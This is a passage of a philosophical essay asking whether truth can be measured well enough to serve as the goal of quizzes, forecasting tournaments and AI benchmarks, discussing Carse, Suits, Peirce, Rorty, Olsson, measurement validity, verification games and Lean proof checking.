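# Can truth be measured well enough to be the goal of a competition?

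## The objection and what a competition needs from its goal

In a truth-seeking competition, people or computer programs try to give correct answers, and whoever comes closest to the truth wins. Examples include pub quizzes, forecasting tournaments where contestants put probabilities on future events, and leaderboards where AI developers rank their models by the share of test questions they get right. The organisers hope to find out who is good at getting things right, and often to make people better at it by giving them something to win.

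One objection to the whole idea runs like this:

1. A competition needs a goal whose attainment someone can settle, since otherwise nobody can declare a winner.
2. Settling it takes an objective measure.
3. Truth has no objective measure.
4. So the competitors can only pursue a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for the truth.

The argument is valid only if "objective measure" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3, which is doubtful.

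Anyone organising such a contest would have to deal with every part of the objection. The organiser would first have to decide whether truth is a sensible goal for people who cannot tell when they have reached it. The philosopher Richard Rorty thought it was not, and if he was right, premise 3 is nearly enough to establish the conclusion. Choosing questions with checkable answers and scoring how close each answer comes are tests of premise 3, while turning the scores into one winner tests premise 1. Premise 3 looks strongest where nobody has the answer. There the organiser has to find out whether premise 2 is true, or whether a contest can work with something less than a measure, such as a judge who hears two opposing arguments. An organiser who rewards honesty instead of truth has accepted the conclusion and deliberately chosen a proxy. How much the conclusion matters depends on how close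 the proxy stays to the truth once competitors try to win points.

### Finite games and their goals

The kind of contest at issue is what the religion scholar James Carse called a finite game in *Finite and Infinite Games* (1986). People play a finite game to win, and it ends when someone has won. For Carse, the only requirement for this is that all the players agree on who the winner is. Referees and spectators don't decide. If officials carry a protesting player off the field, play has stopped, but on Carse's account the game has not concluded. If the players all agree and the referees object, the game is over unless somebody persuades the players that they made a mistake. Carse treats the rules as a kind of contract that makes this agreement possible. The players have to know and accept them before the start, and nobody may change them partway through, because then it would be a different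 game.

This bears on premise 2, since agreement is a weaker requirement than measurement. Two players could agree to let a coin decide, and Carse would have to count the result as a win. Figure skaters compete for medals on marks that judges give partly for beauty, and they mostly accept the result. An objective measure makes it harder for the loser to refuse the result. That matters a good deal in a contest over truth, because a loser who still believes in the losing answer has a reason not to concede, and on Carse's condition one refusal keeps the game open. The practical solution is for everyone to accept a settlement beforehand, meaning a procedure that fixes which answer counts as correct. Then the loser can still think the official answer is wrong and agree about who won. Even for Carse, though, winning seems to depend on more than agreement. If players can be mistaken about who won,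 there must be some fact they are mistaken about, such as whether the ball crossed the line.

Carse's other category is the infinite game, which people play in order to keep playing. It has no fixed end or membership, and the players must change the rules whenever someone's victory threatens to end play. Inquiry over the centuries looks more like this, since newcomers join, methods change, and a field such as physics has no final winner. Carse is wary of contests over knowledge. He describes explaining something to a resistant listener as a fight that succeeds by defeating an opponent, and the winner gains a claim to knowledge that nobody may challenge any longer. A competition that closed questions in that way would harm inquiry. But Carse also allows for finite games inside an infinite one, so a forecasting tournament can have a winner in December while the argument about how to forecast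 continues.

Carse's condition concerns how a game ends, and leaves open what the players are trying to bring about. The philosopher Bernard Suits is the better guide to that. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), he imagined asking a long-distance runner the purpose of entering a race, and found three good answers: to take part, to win, and to cross the finish line ahead of the others. Crossing the line first is different from winning, since a runner could do it by cutting across the infield. Suits called crossing the line first the prelusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game), a state of affairs that one can describe without the rules of the game. Getting a golf ball into a cup is another. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal, such as dropping the ball in by hand, and to win is to reach it by permitted means.

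Truth fits Suits's definition of a goal. "Having given the right population for Lagos" describes a state of affairs without mentioning a quiz. Suits requires only that the state be specific and achievable, and people do achieve it, sometimes by luck. His definition doesn't require that anyone be able to tell whether they have. This hardly matters in golf, where everyone can see the ball in the cup, but in a contest over truth the difficulty is telling whether an answer is right.

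A runner who cuts across the infield reaches the prelusory goal of crossing the finish line but does not win. The reverse can happen in a quiz. A contestant who works out which answers the organiser has on the card, including the wrong ones, wins without reaching the prelusory goal of answering truly, and may have broken no rule.

*Rethinking the notion of prelusory goal*, a paper in *Sport, Ethics and Philosophy*, criticizes Suits's notion, arguing that the goal people have before playing a sport is simply to have an event to take part in and enjoy. That may well be why people turn up, but they still need something to aim for during the event, such as a finish line.

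### What makes a measure objective

People who call a measure objective usually mean that it tracks what it is supposed to track (validity), that repeating it gives the same result (reliability), and that the result does not depend on who applies it.

An example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a measure can be reliable without being valid. A weather station's anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, has jammed and always shows "no wind". It is very reliable, since it gives the same reading at every hour and ten observers who look at the dial will write down the same thing. But it is worthless as a measure because the reading no longer depends on the wind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* quotes the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's definition of validity, under which a test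 is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. The jammed anemometer fails the second condition, because the needle does not move when the wind changes.

Mari, Carbone and colleagues (2017) therefore distinguish whether a result relates to the object from whether it is independent of the person measuring, two conditions that the word "objective" tends to combine. For some philosophers of measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objectivity means that results agree across different instruments, surroundings and models of the measuring process. That is a much harder test than agreement between ten people reading one dial, and a second anemometer on the next hill would have exposed the fault.

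Scores that are repeatable but mean little are common, at least in AI. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks for language models (a benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a way of scoring them). About 81% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer, which leaves almost nothing to the scorer's judgment. Yet almost all had a weakness in the definition of what they measured, the tasks, the scoring or the claims based on the results. Nearly half of the papers that defined their target used a contested definition, and only 53% of all the papers offered evidence that the score measured what it was meant to. Judging validity is itself not very reliable. When two of the experts assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

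The lack of a truth-meter seems enough to establish premise 3, since checking that one worked would require already knowing the truth. Measuring temperature once posed the same problem, because people needed to know the temperature to tell which thermometer was right, and needed a thermometer to know the temperature. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang has described how they solved it through repeated correction. They began with rough sensations of hot and cold and built crude instruments that mostly agreed with them. They then used the instruments to correct the sensations, and better instruments to correct the crude ones.

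Truth even has an advantage over temperature here, because measuring it takes no special instrument. In *Philosophy, politics, and objective truth*, Peter van Inwagen (2013) describes the view, held by many philosophers, that the proposition that the Earth goes round the sun is true because the Earth does go round the sun. If so, one checks whether it is true that the wind is blowing by checking the wind. A claim's truth can then be measured as well as the claim's subject can be, which may be very well, poorly or not at all.

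Every such check is fallible. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, concede that nobody has full knowledge of what is true and that any mechanism for judging it would make errors. Whether this supports the objection depends on what "objective measure" means. If it means a measure free of error, premise 3 is true but premise 2 is false, because stopwatches have errors and races still have winners. If it means a measure that is reasonably valid, reliable and independent of the scorer, premise 2 is plausible, except for judged sports, but premise 3 is no longer obvious, and anyone who holds it has to argue for it subject by subject.

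### Truth and what people confuse with it

Suppose a contest asks whether the wind was blowing at the station at noon, and it was. Then the claim that it was blowing is true, regardless of what the dial showed or what anybody thinks.

Ada reads the dial, has no reason to suspect it, and answers that the air was still. Ada's belief is justified, because good evidence supports it, and the answer is honest, because Ada believes it. But the answer is false, so it is not truthful. Ben reads the same dial and also believes the air was still, but answers "windy", expecting a larger share of the prize if few people give that answer. Ben's answer is truthful but not honest. Cleo dreamed of a gale and sincerely answers "windy", so Cleo's answer is truthful and honest but has no justification.

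Accuracy becomes relevant when answers have degrees. If the contest asks for probabilities and the correct answer is wind, Emil's 90% on wind is closer to the truth than Dina's 60%, by an amount that depends on the score in use. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for AI models, makes a similar distinction between accuracy and honesty. It measures honesty by comparing what a model states with what it believes, and accuracy by comparing what it believes with the known answer.

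An organiser has to know whether the prize is for truthfulness or honesty, because each calls for a different check. According to Evans and colleagues, one checks whether a statement is truthful by comparing it with the world, and whether it is honest by comparing it with the speaker's belief. The two goals also require different things of contestants. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the speaker thinks most probable. They point out that anyone can always give such an answer, whereas a truthful answer may take knowledge the speaker does not have.

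If the organiser settles the question by the station's official record, which comes from the jammed anemometer, Ada wins and Ben and Cleo lose, even though they were right. If they all accepted the record in advance and still do, the game is properly over by Carse's condition. Points went for matching the record, so the record was a bad proxy for the wind in this round. This does not establish the conclusion in step 4, because Ada was trying to find out about the wind and went about it sensibly.

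An organiser with enough questions can mark the answers without judging the reasons, because contestants with good reasons tend to be right more often in the long run. Most anemometers work, so over a hundred weather stations a contestant who trusts instruments will be right far more often than one who trusts dreams. With only one question, it may be fairer to reward the justification directly and give Ada the prize for reasoning well.

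### How good the measure has to be

Whether truth can be measured well enough to be the goal of a competition depends on what people do with the results. In *3 Levels of Rationality Verification*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) asked how to check whether training in rationality works, and sorted the possible methods into reputational, experimental and organisational.

A reputational method keeps a teacher or a school honest with itself. Yudkowsky's example is the martial arts. A master who sometimes fights realistic duels against other schools, and does not lose too often, has a reputation based on demonstrated skill. Where schools never compete, reputations rest on charisma and good stories, and some masters come to believe that they have chi powers. Duels stop the worst of this self-deception, even though they don't measure anything precisely.

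An experimental method has to do more, since a researcher needs a standard measurement to apply to a hundred students taught one way and a hundred taught another. It can still be fairly crude. Asking people to rate how good they feel from 1 to 10 has turned out to be a useful measure of happiness when researchers average many answers. An organisational method is one that still works when people have a reason to game it. A hedge fund that wanted to hire the happiest applicants could not use the 1-to-10 question, because every applicant would soon learn to say 10.

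Yudkowsky notes that noise also matters more at the organisational level, because averaging no longer helps. Suppose each test score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a study with 100 people in each group, the error in a group's average has a standard deviation of only 1 point (10/√100), so a true gap of 5 points between two teaching methods will show up almost every time, leaving aside differences between the people themselves. If two single contestants compete with the same true gap, the error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2). If the errors follow a bell curve, the better contestant finishes ahead only about 64% of the time.

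A set of questions can measure accuracy well enough for forecasters to check their own progress, or for a study to compare two ways of training forecasters, and still fail as the basis for a tournament with money on it. A tournament singles out individuals and gives them a reason to look for ways to score points without being more accurate. Yudkowsky argues that when a method of verification can be gamed, the whole field adapts to gaming it. On his account, some hedge funds post good returns by selling puts, a kind of insurance against falling prices that brings in steady money until the market drops. But he also grants that universities still manage to teach engineers, even though their exams are far from perfect.

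## Whether truth can be a goal if nobody can tell when it is reached

Inquirers cannot see when they have reached the truth the way golfers can see the ball in the cup, because people usually feel as sure of their false beliefs as of their true ones. Several philosophers have concluded that truth is not the goal of inquiry, even in science, where most people are not competing for a prize. If they are right, a competition for truth looks hopeless, because the organiser would be rewarding people for reaching something that nobody can recognise.

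### Settled belief and justified belief

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce argued that the only object of inquiry is to settle opinion. Doubt is uncomfortable, and people struggle to get rid of it. Peirce called this struggle inquiry, and reasoned that it begins and ends with the doubt. Once people have a firm opinion, they are satisfied "whether the belief be true or false", though they may imagine that they want a true one. Peirce granted that people seek beliefs they think are true, but he thought this added nothing, because everyone thinks each of their own beliefs is true.

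Someone who wanted only a settled mind could easily get one by picking an answer and avoiding whatever might disturb it. Peirce knew people who did this, including a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his opinion on free trade. He called this the method of tenacity and had little objection to anyone who could keep it up. But few people can, because sooner or later they notice that others think differently and that those opinions may be as good as their own. A contest makes the disagreement hard to miss, since the contestants can compare answers.

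Peirce was also less opposed to truth than the famous passage suggests. Later in the same essay, he wrote of real things that do not depend on anyone's opinion of them. David Wiggins (2004), in *Reflections on Inquiry and Truth Arising from Peirce's Method*, quotes a summary in which Peirce described the essay as showing how the idea of truth gradually develops, through experience, from the settlement of belief.

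Richard Rorty replaced settled belief with justified belief. Suppose Ada, who read "no wind" off the jammed dial, starts to doubt whether the air was still. She can collect more reasons for and against by looking at the trees or telephoning the next station, and she would do the same to find out whether her belief was justified. Rorty (1998) concluded in *Is Truth a Goal of Inquiry?*, first published in 1995, that assessing truth and assessing justification are "the same activity" when the question is what to believe now. Pragmatists hold that what makes no difference to practice should make no difference to philosophy, so Rorty saw no use for truth as an additional aim. He also thought philosophers should ignore doubts too abstract for anyone to resolve, such as Descartes's.

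*Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* (2005), a paper critical of Rorty, explains his view with an archer who wants both to hit bull's-eyes and to please the goddess Diana. Since there is no Diana, the archer is only trying to hit bull's-eyes, whatever the archer thinks. Rorty took the same view of scientists who say they want truth as well as justification. But the paper points out that the lack of a practical difference between two goals is not enough to show that they are one goal. If Diana did exist, and only bull's-eyes pleased her, the archer would shoot the same way and still have two goals.

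Rorty therefore needed a second premise, that truth is not there to aim at. He took it from minimalism, the view that calling "snow is white" true says only that snow is white. On this view, truth is not a property that some claims have and others lack. A quiz organiser could accept all of this and still check the answer "windy" by finding out whether it is windy.

Donald Davidson is a more awkward case for the organiser, because he believed in objective truth but denied that it was a goal. In *Truth Rehabilitated* he argued that nobody can see truth as a target or recognise it after hitting it. *Davidson and Rorty on Truth* (Sandbothe, 2003) recounts his argument that nobody could interpret what speakers say without taking most of their beliefs to be true. He also thought that limiting truth to what people can ascertain would deprive it of its role as a standard between people. So on his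 account most beliefs are true, but believers cannot tell which ones. This matters for a competition only if nobody else can tell either.

### A rule that comes too late

The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss have a related objection to truth as a rule for belief. They consider someone trying to follow the rule "believe a claim if and only if it is true". A trader can follow a rule such as "buy when the price is low" by checking the price and then deciding whether to buy. But checking whether a claim is true already means forming a belief about it, which leaves nothing to decide. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, adds that the rule endorses whatever conclusion the believer reaches. In *The Truth Norm and Guidance* (2010), they compare the rule to an oracle whose only advice is to work it out for yourself.

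Steglich-Petersen, in *The No Guidance Argument*, agrees that the truth rule is useless for finding out whether a claim is true, but thinks it is useful for settling which considerations count. Suppose someone instead followed the rule of believing whatever is pleasant to believe. That person would reject an unpleasant truth because of how believing it would feel, whereas a follower of the truth rule would look at the evidence and accept it. The rule therefore affects what people believe. Glüer and Wikforss reply that this stretches the notion of guidance too far.

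Steglich-Petersen's point seems enough for contestants. "Give the true answer" doesn't help them work out the population of Lagos, but it does exclude policies such as giving the most popular answer or the one the organiser probably has on the card. The objection doesn't apply to the organiser, whose rule is "award the point if and only if the answer is true". Awarding a point is a different act from forming a belief about Lagos, so the organiser can look up the population before awarding the point, just as the trader checks the price before buying.

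### Where truth and justification differ

Rorty debated these questions with the French philosopher Pascal Engel in *What's the Use of Truth?* (2007). Engel used the Loch Ness monster to argue that "true" does not mean the same as "justified". If it did, denying that the monster exists would only mean that nobody is justified in asserting that it does, which is a claim about the evidence rather than the lake. Before anyone had searched the lake or reported a sighting, nobody was justified in asserting that the monster existed, but whether it existed was still an open question.

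Crispin Wright had already given a more detailed version of this argument in *Truth and Objectivity*. For any claim P that is either true or false, "not P" is true exactly when P is not true. If being true were the same as being justified, "not P" would be justified exactly when P was not justified. But when the evidence is neutral, neither P nor "not P" is justified. For example, if a contest asks whether the number of coins in a sealed jar is odd or even, nobody has a good reason for either answer, yet one of them is right, and the organiser can open the jar and count.

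Engel also imagined a whole community of brainwashed people. He argued that we would call their beliefs justified but false, not merely justified to one audience and unjustified to another. Rorty could agree, because by the time of the debate he accepted that truth and justification are different concepts. He denied that the difference affects what anyone does. Engel's examples show that the two words differ in meaning, which does not refute that claim.

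*Pragmatism, Truth, and Inquiry* disputes the claim about practice with an example from *The Simpsons*. Homer believes that the police have arrested Bart. Marge can find out whether this belief is justified by asking about Homer, such as what he heard and whether he ignored anything, but to find out whether it is true she has to ask about Bart. She may well decide that the belief is true but unjustified, because it came from a hallucination. Rorty's argument that assessing truth and assessing justification are a single activity was about what I should believe now, whereas Marge is assessing someone else's belief. Competition organisers are always in her position, since they assess the contestants' beliefs.

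Huw Price, another pragmatist, argues that the difference between truth and justification shows in how people disagree. Price (2026), *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, restates an argument he first presented in 1999 with Rorty in the room. Suppose speakers required of one another only that they have good reasons for what they say. Ada says the air was still, because the dial showed no wind. A neighbour who felt a gust says it was windy. Both have good reasons, so neither has any ground for objecting to the other. Conversation would become what Price calls "a mere roll call of individual opinion". In reality the two would object and look for the mistake. Price takes this as evidence that people hold each other to a norm of truth as well as a norm of justification, and that the norm of truth changes their behaviour a great deal. Rorty appealed to Davidson in reply, and Price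 now argues that Davidson's views support his own side.

Price's norm makes contestants rivals over the answer, since Ada and the neighbour cannot both be right about the wind. An organiser could mark their reasoning instead, as skating judges mark performance. Ada and the neighbour could then tie for first while contradicting each other.

### What makes a goal rational

The fullest reply to Peirce and Rorty comes from the philosopher Erik Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*. Engel was willing to grant that truth is not a goal of inquiry in any deep sense, and claimed only that people try to change a belief when they discover it is false. Olsson thought this conceded too much. He drew on management theory, where a common rule is that goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound. Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson had developed this rule into a more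 careful account in *When Is a Goal Rational?* (2005).

Their starting point is that people normally set goals in order to achieve them. A goal is achievement-inducing if setting it makes success more likely. For a person S and a goal G,

P(S attains G | S sets G as a goal) > P(S attains G).

On their account, a goal is rational if it does this job well enough. As it stands, the formula would rule out ideals that nobody can fully reach, perhaps including Sweden's "vision zero" for transport, which says that in the long run nobody should die or be seriously injured in traffic. Olsson therefore also counts partial success and getting closer to the goal. The formula would also make raising one's hand an excellent goal, because anyone who sets it is almost certain to succeed, so he uses it only to choose between goals that are equally attractive on other grounds.

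What makes a goal likely to work depends on what people can know, what they can do and what they want:

- A precise goal gives a direction and a deadline. "A better society" gives neither. "Substantially fewer unemployed people in Sweden" gives a direction but no deadline.
- A goal is end-state evaluable if it is possible to know whether one has reached it. A target for an air pollutant far below what instruments can detect would fail.
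- A goal is progressively evaluable if one can tell how far there is still to go. This matters most for distant goals, because people need to know whether to continue or change course.
- An approachable goal is one that people can reach at least in part. Goals differ in how close people can get, how surely and at what cost. Becoming a wizard with real magical powers fails completely.
- A motivating goal makes people try harder or for longer.

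These criteria can conflict. Olsson borrows an example from Edvardsson and Hansson about a team with 20 games to play. The coach could tell the players to win 12 games by at least two goals, win three more by at least one, and never lose by more than one, or could tell them to beat everybody hands down. The detailed instruction is a better guide to action, but the vague one may well produce more wins because it is more inspiring.

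Olsson admits that "find the truth" does badly on several of the criteria. It gives little direction beyond the advice to use reliable methods, and it is not obvious that anyone could judge whether it has been reached. It is also too easy to satisfy, since a theory that is true by logic alone would do. Inquirers want informative theories too, but the more informative a theory is, for example about the causes of a particular cancer, the less likely it is to be true. A competition avoids the problem of trivially true answers because the organiser chooses the questions. A contestant asked for the population of Lagos can't answer that it is either above 10 million or not.

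### Two principles and a pollution meter

With this vocabulary Olsson can state what he thinks Peirce and Rorty were assuming. Two goals are end-state evaluation equivalent for a person who, on reaching one of them, cannot tell which of the two it was. Belief and true belief are equivalent in this sense, because from the inside they look the same. True belief is also the logically stronger goal, since anyone who has a true belief has a belief. What Olsson calls Peirce's Principle then gives the conclusion that belief is the better goal:

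If two goals are end-state evaluation equivalent for someone, and one is logically stronger, the weaker one is more rational for that person.

Rorty could not use this principle, because neither true belief nor justified belief guarantees the other. Ada had justification without truth, and Cleo had truth without justification. But the goal of justified belief does give clearer directions, such as to collect evidence and answer objections. So Olsson attributes to him a different assumption, Rorty's Principle:

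If two goals are end-state evaluation equivalent for someone, and one gives a more complete direction, that one is more rational for that person.

Olsson's counterexample to Peirce's Principle is a meter that indicates whether a dangerous pollutant in the air exceeds an international limit. No other device can do this, and the meter is sometimes wrong. One goal is to use the meter and correctly determine whether the air is free of the pollution. A weaker goal is just to use the meter. Somebody who has taken a reading cannot tell whether they have also reached the stronger goal, because a wrong reading looks like a right one. Peirce's Principle therefore makes just using the meter the more rational goal. Olsson finds this hard to accept. The weaker goal is certainly easier to achieve, but the stronger one is more inspiring, and he thinks this may make up for its difficulty.

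He doesn't say what the inspired person would do differently, but it is easy to think of an example. Suppose the meter is wrong one time in ten, and its errors are independent. Someone who only wants to use the meter can stop after one reading, while someone who wants to be right might take three and go with the majority, which will be wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Neither can tell on any given day whether they were right, but the second person is right more often because they aimed at the right answer. Repeated readings would not help with a fault like the jammed anemometer's.

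This counterexample works well against Peirce's Principle but less well against Rorty's, for which Olsson gives no separate one. A Rortyan would recommend reaching a justified view of the air, not merely using the meter, and anyone who knew about the misfires would need several readings to do that. The goal of justification therefore seems to lead to the same three readings as the goal of truth.

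Olsson's case against Rorty therefore depends mostly on motivation. He argues that many people, especially scientists, will go to almost any length to find out the truth, even when it has little practical importance. That is plausible, but the research he summarises gives it mixed support. It found that people put in more effort when a goal is explicit and specific than when they are told to do their best, and often try harder when they can check their progress. "Find the truth" seems closer to "do your best" than to a specific goal. Finding the right answer to a particular question is much more specific, so the same research may support truth as a goal better in a quiz than in inquiry in general.

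### Truth on one level, justification on another

Olsson proposes keeping both truth and justification as goals. Edvardsson and Hansson had suggested setting more precise targets below an inspiring goal. In inquiry, truth would be the higher goal that motivates people, and justification would be the working target they use to decide what to do next. Alternatively, one could combine the two into the single goal of justified true belief, which philosophers traditionally called knowledge.

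Olsson compares this to a university that wants to produce high-quality research. Quality is hard to assess directly, so the leadership adopts indicators such as well-cited articles and books from established publishers. By Rorty's reasoning, the university could then drop the goal of quality, since it can establish quality only through the indicators. Olsson thinks this would be a mistake because that goal may matter a great deal to the staff.

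There may be a better reason for keeping truth as a goal, one that doesn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm. A university that cared only about its indicators would have no reason to replace one that had stopped tracking good research. Similarly, the organiser of the wind contest needs some idea of the wind, apart from the official record, to see that the jammed anemometer should be replaced before next year. Rorty could describe this as preparing to justify the record to a better-informed audience, but the organiser would still have to say what that audience was better informed about.

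Peter Kroes, replying to an earlier version of Olsson's argument, worried that a goal is dangerous if it is highly motivating and impossible to check. People may persuade themselves that they have reached it and then go to almost any length to defend "their truth". He gave scientists who cling to an old paradigm as an example, and religion as a worse one. Olsson answered that Thomas Kuhn, on whose history of science Kroes was relying, thought commitment to a paradigm was necessary for successful normal science. This at least partly answers the example of scientists, but not that of religion. Rorty had a similar worry, that pursuing truth is bad for tolerance and solidarity, whereas seeking justification makes people humbler. Olsson responded that giving up on truth might be too great a sacrifice, and that the supposed benefits rest on bold empirical claims. Contestants who are certain of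 a wrong answer are less dangerous, because they have agreed in advance to let someone else settle the matter.

### From inquiry to a prize

Olsson was defending truth as a goal of inquiry, and the two-level answer doesn't carry over to a competition as it stands. In that answer, truth motivates people and justification is the working target. In a competition the prize can motivate people, and a judge who rewarded justification would give the point to Ada, who was wrong about the wind. For contestants to win by reaching the truth, someone has to be able to tell whether they have reached it. Olsson's largest concession is that inquirers cannot tell whether they have reached a true belief or only a justified one.

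Admitting that nobody can tell when they have reached the truth concedes less than it seems. Olsson's example of a goal that needs end-state evaluation, meaning that people must be able to tell whether they have reached it, is getting to Geneva by the end of the day. The traveller must be able to determine which city this is. But a traveller who got off at Lausanne, and has good reason to think it is Geneva, cannot tell the difference either. Nobody can tell whether they have reached Geneva, or whether a golf ball is in the cup, by the standard that excludes truth, because a perfect illusion of success would look the same as success. If ordinary, fallible checking is good enough for reaching Geneva, it is also good enough for the claim "this city is Geneva". Whether people can tell that they have reached the truth then depends on what the claim is about.

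Whether we can tell a true belief from one that is only well supported also depends on who is checking and when. Rorty's argument is about what I should believe now. A contestant who predicts on Monday that it will rain at the station on Friday cannot yet make that distinction, but anyone at the station can tell by Friday night whether it rained.

Rorty would reply that the people at the station have only their own justification to go on, and that a later audience might know better still. If so, the contest rewards answers that a well-placed audience will accept, and truth again plays no part. But the choice of audience makes a practical difference. Contestants in a debate decided by the spectators' vote have reason to study the spectators, whereas contestants in the rain contest have reason to study the weather, because their audience will go by what falls on Friday. *Pragmatism, Truth,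 and Inquiry* makes the general point that pursuing the truth and trying to meet an audience's standards are different activities in practice. By the pragmatists' own test, that difference should then matter to philosophy.

A contest with many questions also needs a way of telling who has got further, and the goal of truth alone does not provide one. In *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, Treanor discusses Wayne Riggs's example of two quality inspectors at a widget company. Mr Nervous let through one working widget in a year and no defective ones. Ms Careless let through 90,000 working widgets and 10,000 defective ones. Which of them did better depends on how bad a defective widget is. If the company adds one point for each working widget and subtracts *k* points for each defective one, Careless scores 90,000 − 10,000*k* and Nervous scores 1, so Careless is ahead as long as *k* is less than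 about 9.

People forming beliefs also have to choose between gaining truths and avoiding errors, and wanting the truth doesn't determine which should come first. William James thought that how people make this choice could affect their whole intellectual life. Treanor rejects the idea that these are two separate goals, and with it the idea that counting beliefs can measure how much truth a person has. A competition organiser has an easier problem than the philosophers, because everyone answers the same questions, which makes counting reasonable, and the rules can set the penalty for a wrong answer before anyone starts.

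Even Rorty's defenders leave room for a contest of this kind. In *Taking Rorty Seriously*, Gascoigne and Bacon argue that philosophy becomes less useful when it takes truth seriously "as opposed to truths". A quiz with 20 questions needs 20 truths but no theory of what they have in common. Someone must be able to establish each truth by the time the prizes are awarded. There is a true answer to whether it rained where the station now stands on the day Julius Caesar was born, and a historian might sincerely want to know it. But without a record of that day's weather, a quiz organiser could not tell which answers were right.

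## Choosing questions whose answers can be settled

The organiser of a competition needs questions that someone can settle before the prizes are awarded, which rules out asking whether it rained on the day Caesar was born. The most reliable way to settle a question is to have a computer check a proof, but this works only in mathematics and closely related subjects. For most other questions, the organiser can observe the answer directly, use published figures, or ask a panel to vote. Each of these methods requires contestants to trust other people more than the one before, and some of those people may have a financial stake in the result.

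### Claims as games

Logicians can turn a mathematical claim into a contest that needs no judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes the rules, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka worked out. One player, the verifier, tries to show that a sentence is true, and the other, the falsifier, tries to show that it is false. The verifier picks an object when the sentence begins with "there is", and chooses which half to continue with when two halves are joined by "or". The falsifier makes these choices for "for every" and "and". At "not", the players swap roles. Each move removes a piece of the sentence until what remains is simple enough for anyone to check, such as 1 + 3 = 4.

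Suppose the only numbers are 1, 2 and 3, and the sentence is "for every *x* there is a *y* such that *x* + *y* = 4". The falsifier picks *x*, and the verifier answers with 4 − *x* and always wins. If the sentence is instead "there is a *y* such that for every *x*, *x* + *y* = 4", the verifier has to go first. If the verifier picks 2, the falsifier can pick 1, and 1 + 2 is not 4. The other choices fail in the same way.

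A sentence is true exactly when the verifier has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the falsifier does. The verifier can win a single play even when the sentence is false, if the falsifier makes a careless move, such as answering 2 with 2 in the second game. Because a sentence has a finite number of pieces, every play ends after a limited number of moves. In any game like that, one of the two players must have a winning strategy, so every sentence is either true or false.

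Each play can be settled even when there are infinitely many numbers to choose from. For the claim "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", the falsifier names an even number above 2, the verifier names two primes, and simple arithmetic decides who wins. But a verifier who has won a million plays has dealt with at most a million even numbers, so showing that the verifier has a winning strategy takes a proof.

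The computer scientist Karl Lieberherr and his students built tournaments out of such games. Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues (2015) describe the rules in *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge in Formal Sciences*. Two players see a claim, and each chooses whether to defend or attack it. If both choose the same side, one must take the other side as devil's advocate. In the version the group prefers, they then play twice so that each plays devil's advocate once.

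For example, the claim might be that three weighings on a balance are always enough to find the one heavy coin among 30. The defender chooses which coins to weigh, and the attacker decides which way the balance tips, as long as the answers are consistent. The claim is false. Each weighing has three possible outcomes, so the attacker can always choose one that leaves at least a third of the coins that could still be the heavy one. At least 10 coins remain after the first weighing, 4 after the second and 2 after the third. With 27 coins the claim would be true, because the defender can get down to 9, then 3, then 1. The organiser doesn't need to know any of this and only has to check that the moves are legal.

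Counting wins is a poor way to rank players, because friends could lose to each other on purpose. Abdelmeged and colleagues therefore require that a player's rank not change because of games between other people, or games the player lost as devil's advocate. They also require that winning never lower a player's rank and losing never raise it. They prove that any ranking that meets all these conditions must depend only on faults, which are losses on a side the player freely chose. In one of their examples, a player with four wins and two faults comes first by wins, ahead of a player with three wins and no faults, but counting faults reverses their order. Counting faults also gives a perfect record to anyone who never plays, so the organiser has to make everybody take part.

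The paper says only that a win indicates which side is right. If every contestant thinks three weighings are enough for 30 coins, and no devil's advocate finds the right replies, the false claim survives and nobody commits a fault. The results would look the same if the claim were true, so these tournaments measure how well people can defend a claim against the opponents who turned up.

### What a proof checker settles

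With a formal proof, it no longer matters how good the opponents are. Each step in the proof is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Many mathematicians now use a programming language called Lean for this, in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Anyone who accepts the result is trusting the axioms, the kernel and the computer it runs on, and is also trusting that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

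Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that led Lean to accept an invalid proof. The security company found the bug in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. If the piece was requested from an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled program gave the whole string. Together, the two results "proved" that an empty string is not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this could be used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean marked that proof as correct.

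The trick relied on an optional shortcut that trusts compiled code, not on a flaw in the kernel. Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms showed the shortcut as an extra axiom, so an organiser can guard against this trick by listing the permitted axioms in the rules. Developers fully fixed the problem within five days.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs a contest of this kind for AI models, with 68 conjectures taken from problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model scores by submitting a Lean proof of a conjecture or of its negation, and a separate program checks the proof. A correct guess without a proof scores nothing. Rewarding justification in the wind contest would have given the prize to Ada, who was wrong. Here the organiser can reward justification and truth together, because a proof from true axioms can't have a false conclusion.

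### True sentences without a proof

Proof checkers can confirm only what people or machines have proved, which leaves out some true statements. Even in the arithmetic of whole numbers, no general method can tell true statements from false ones.

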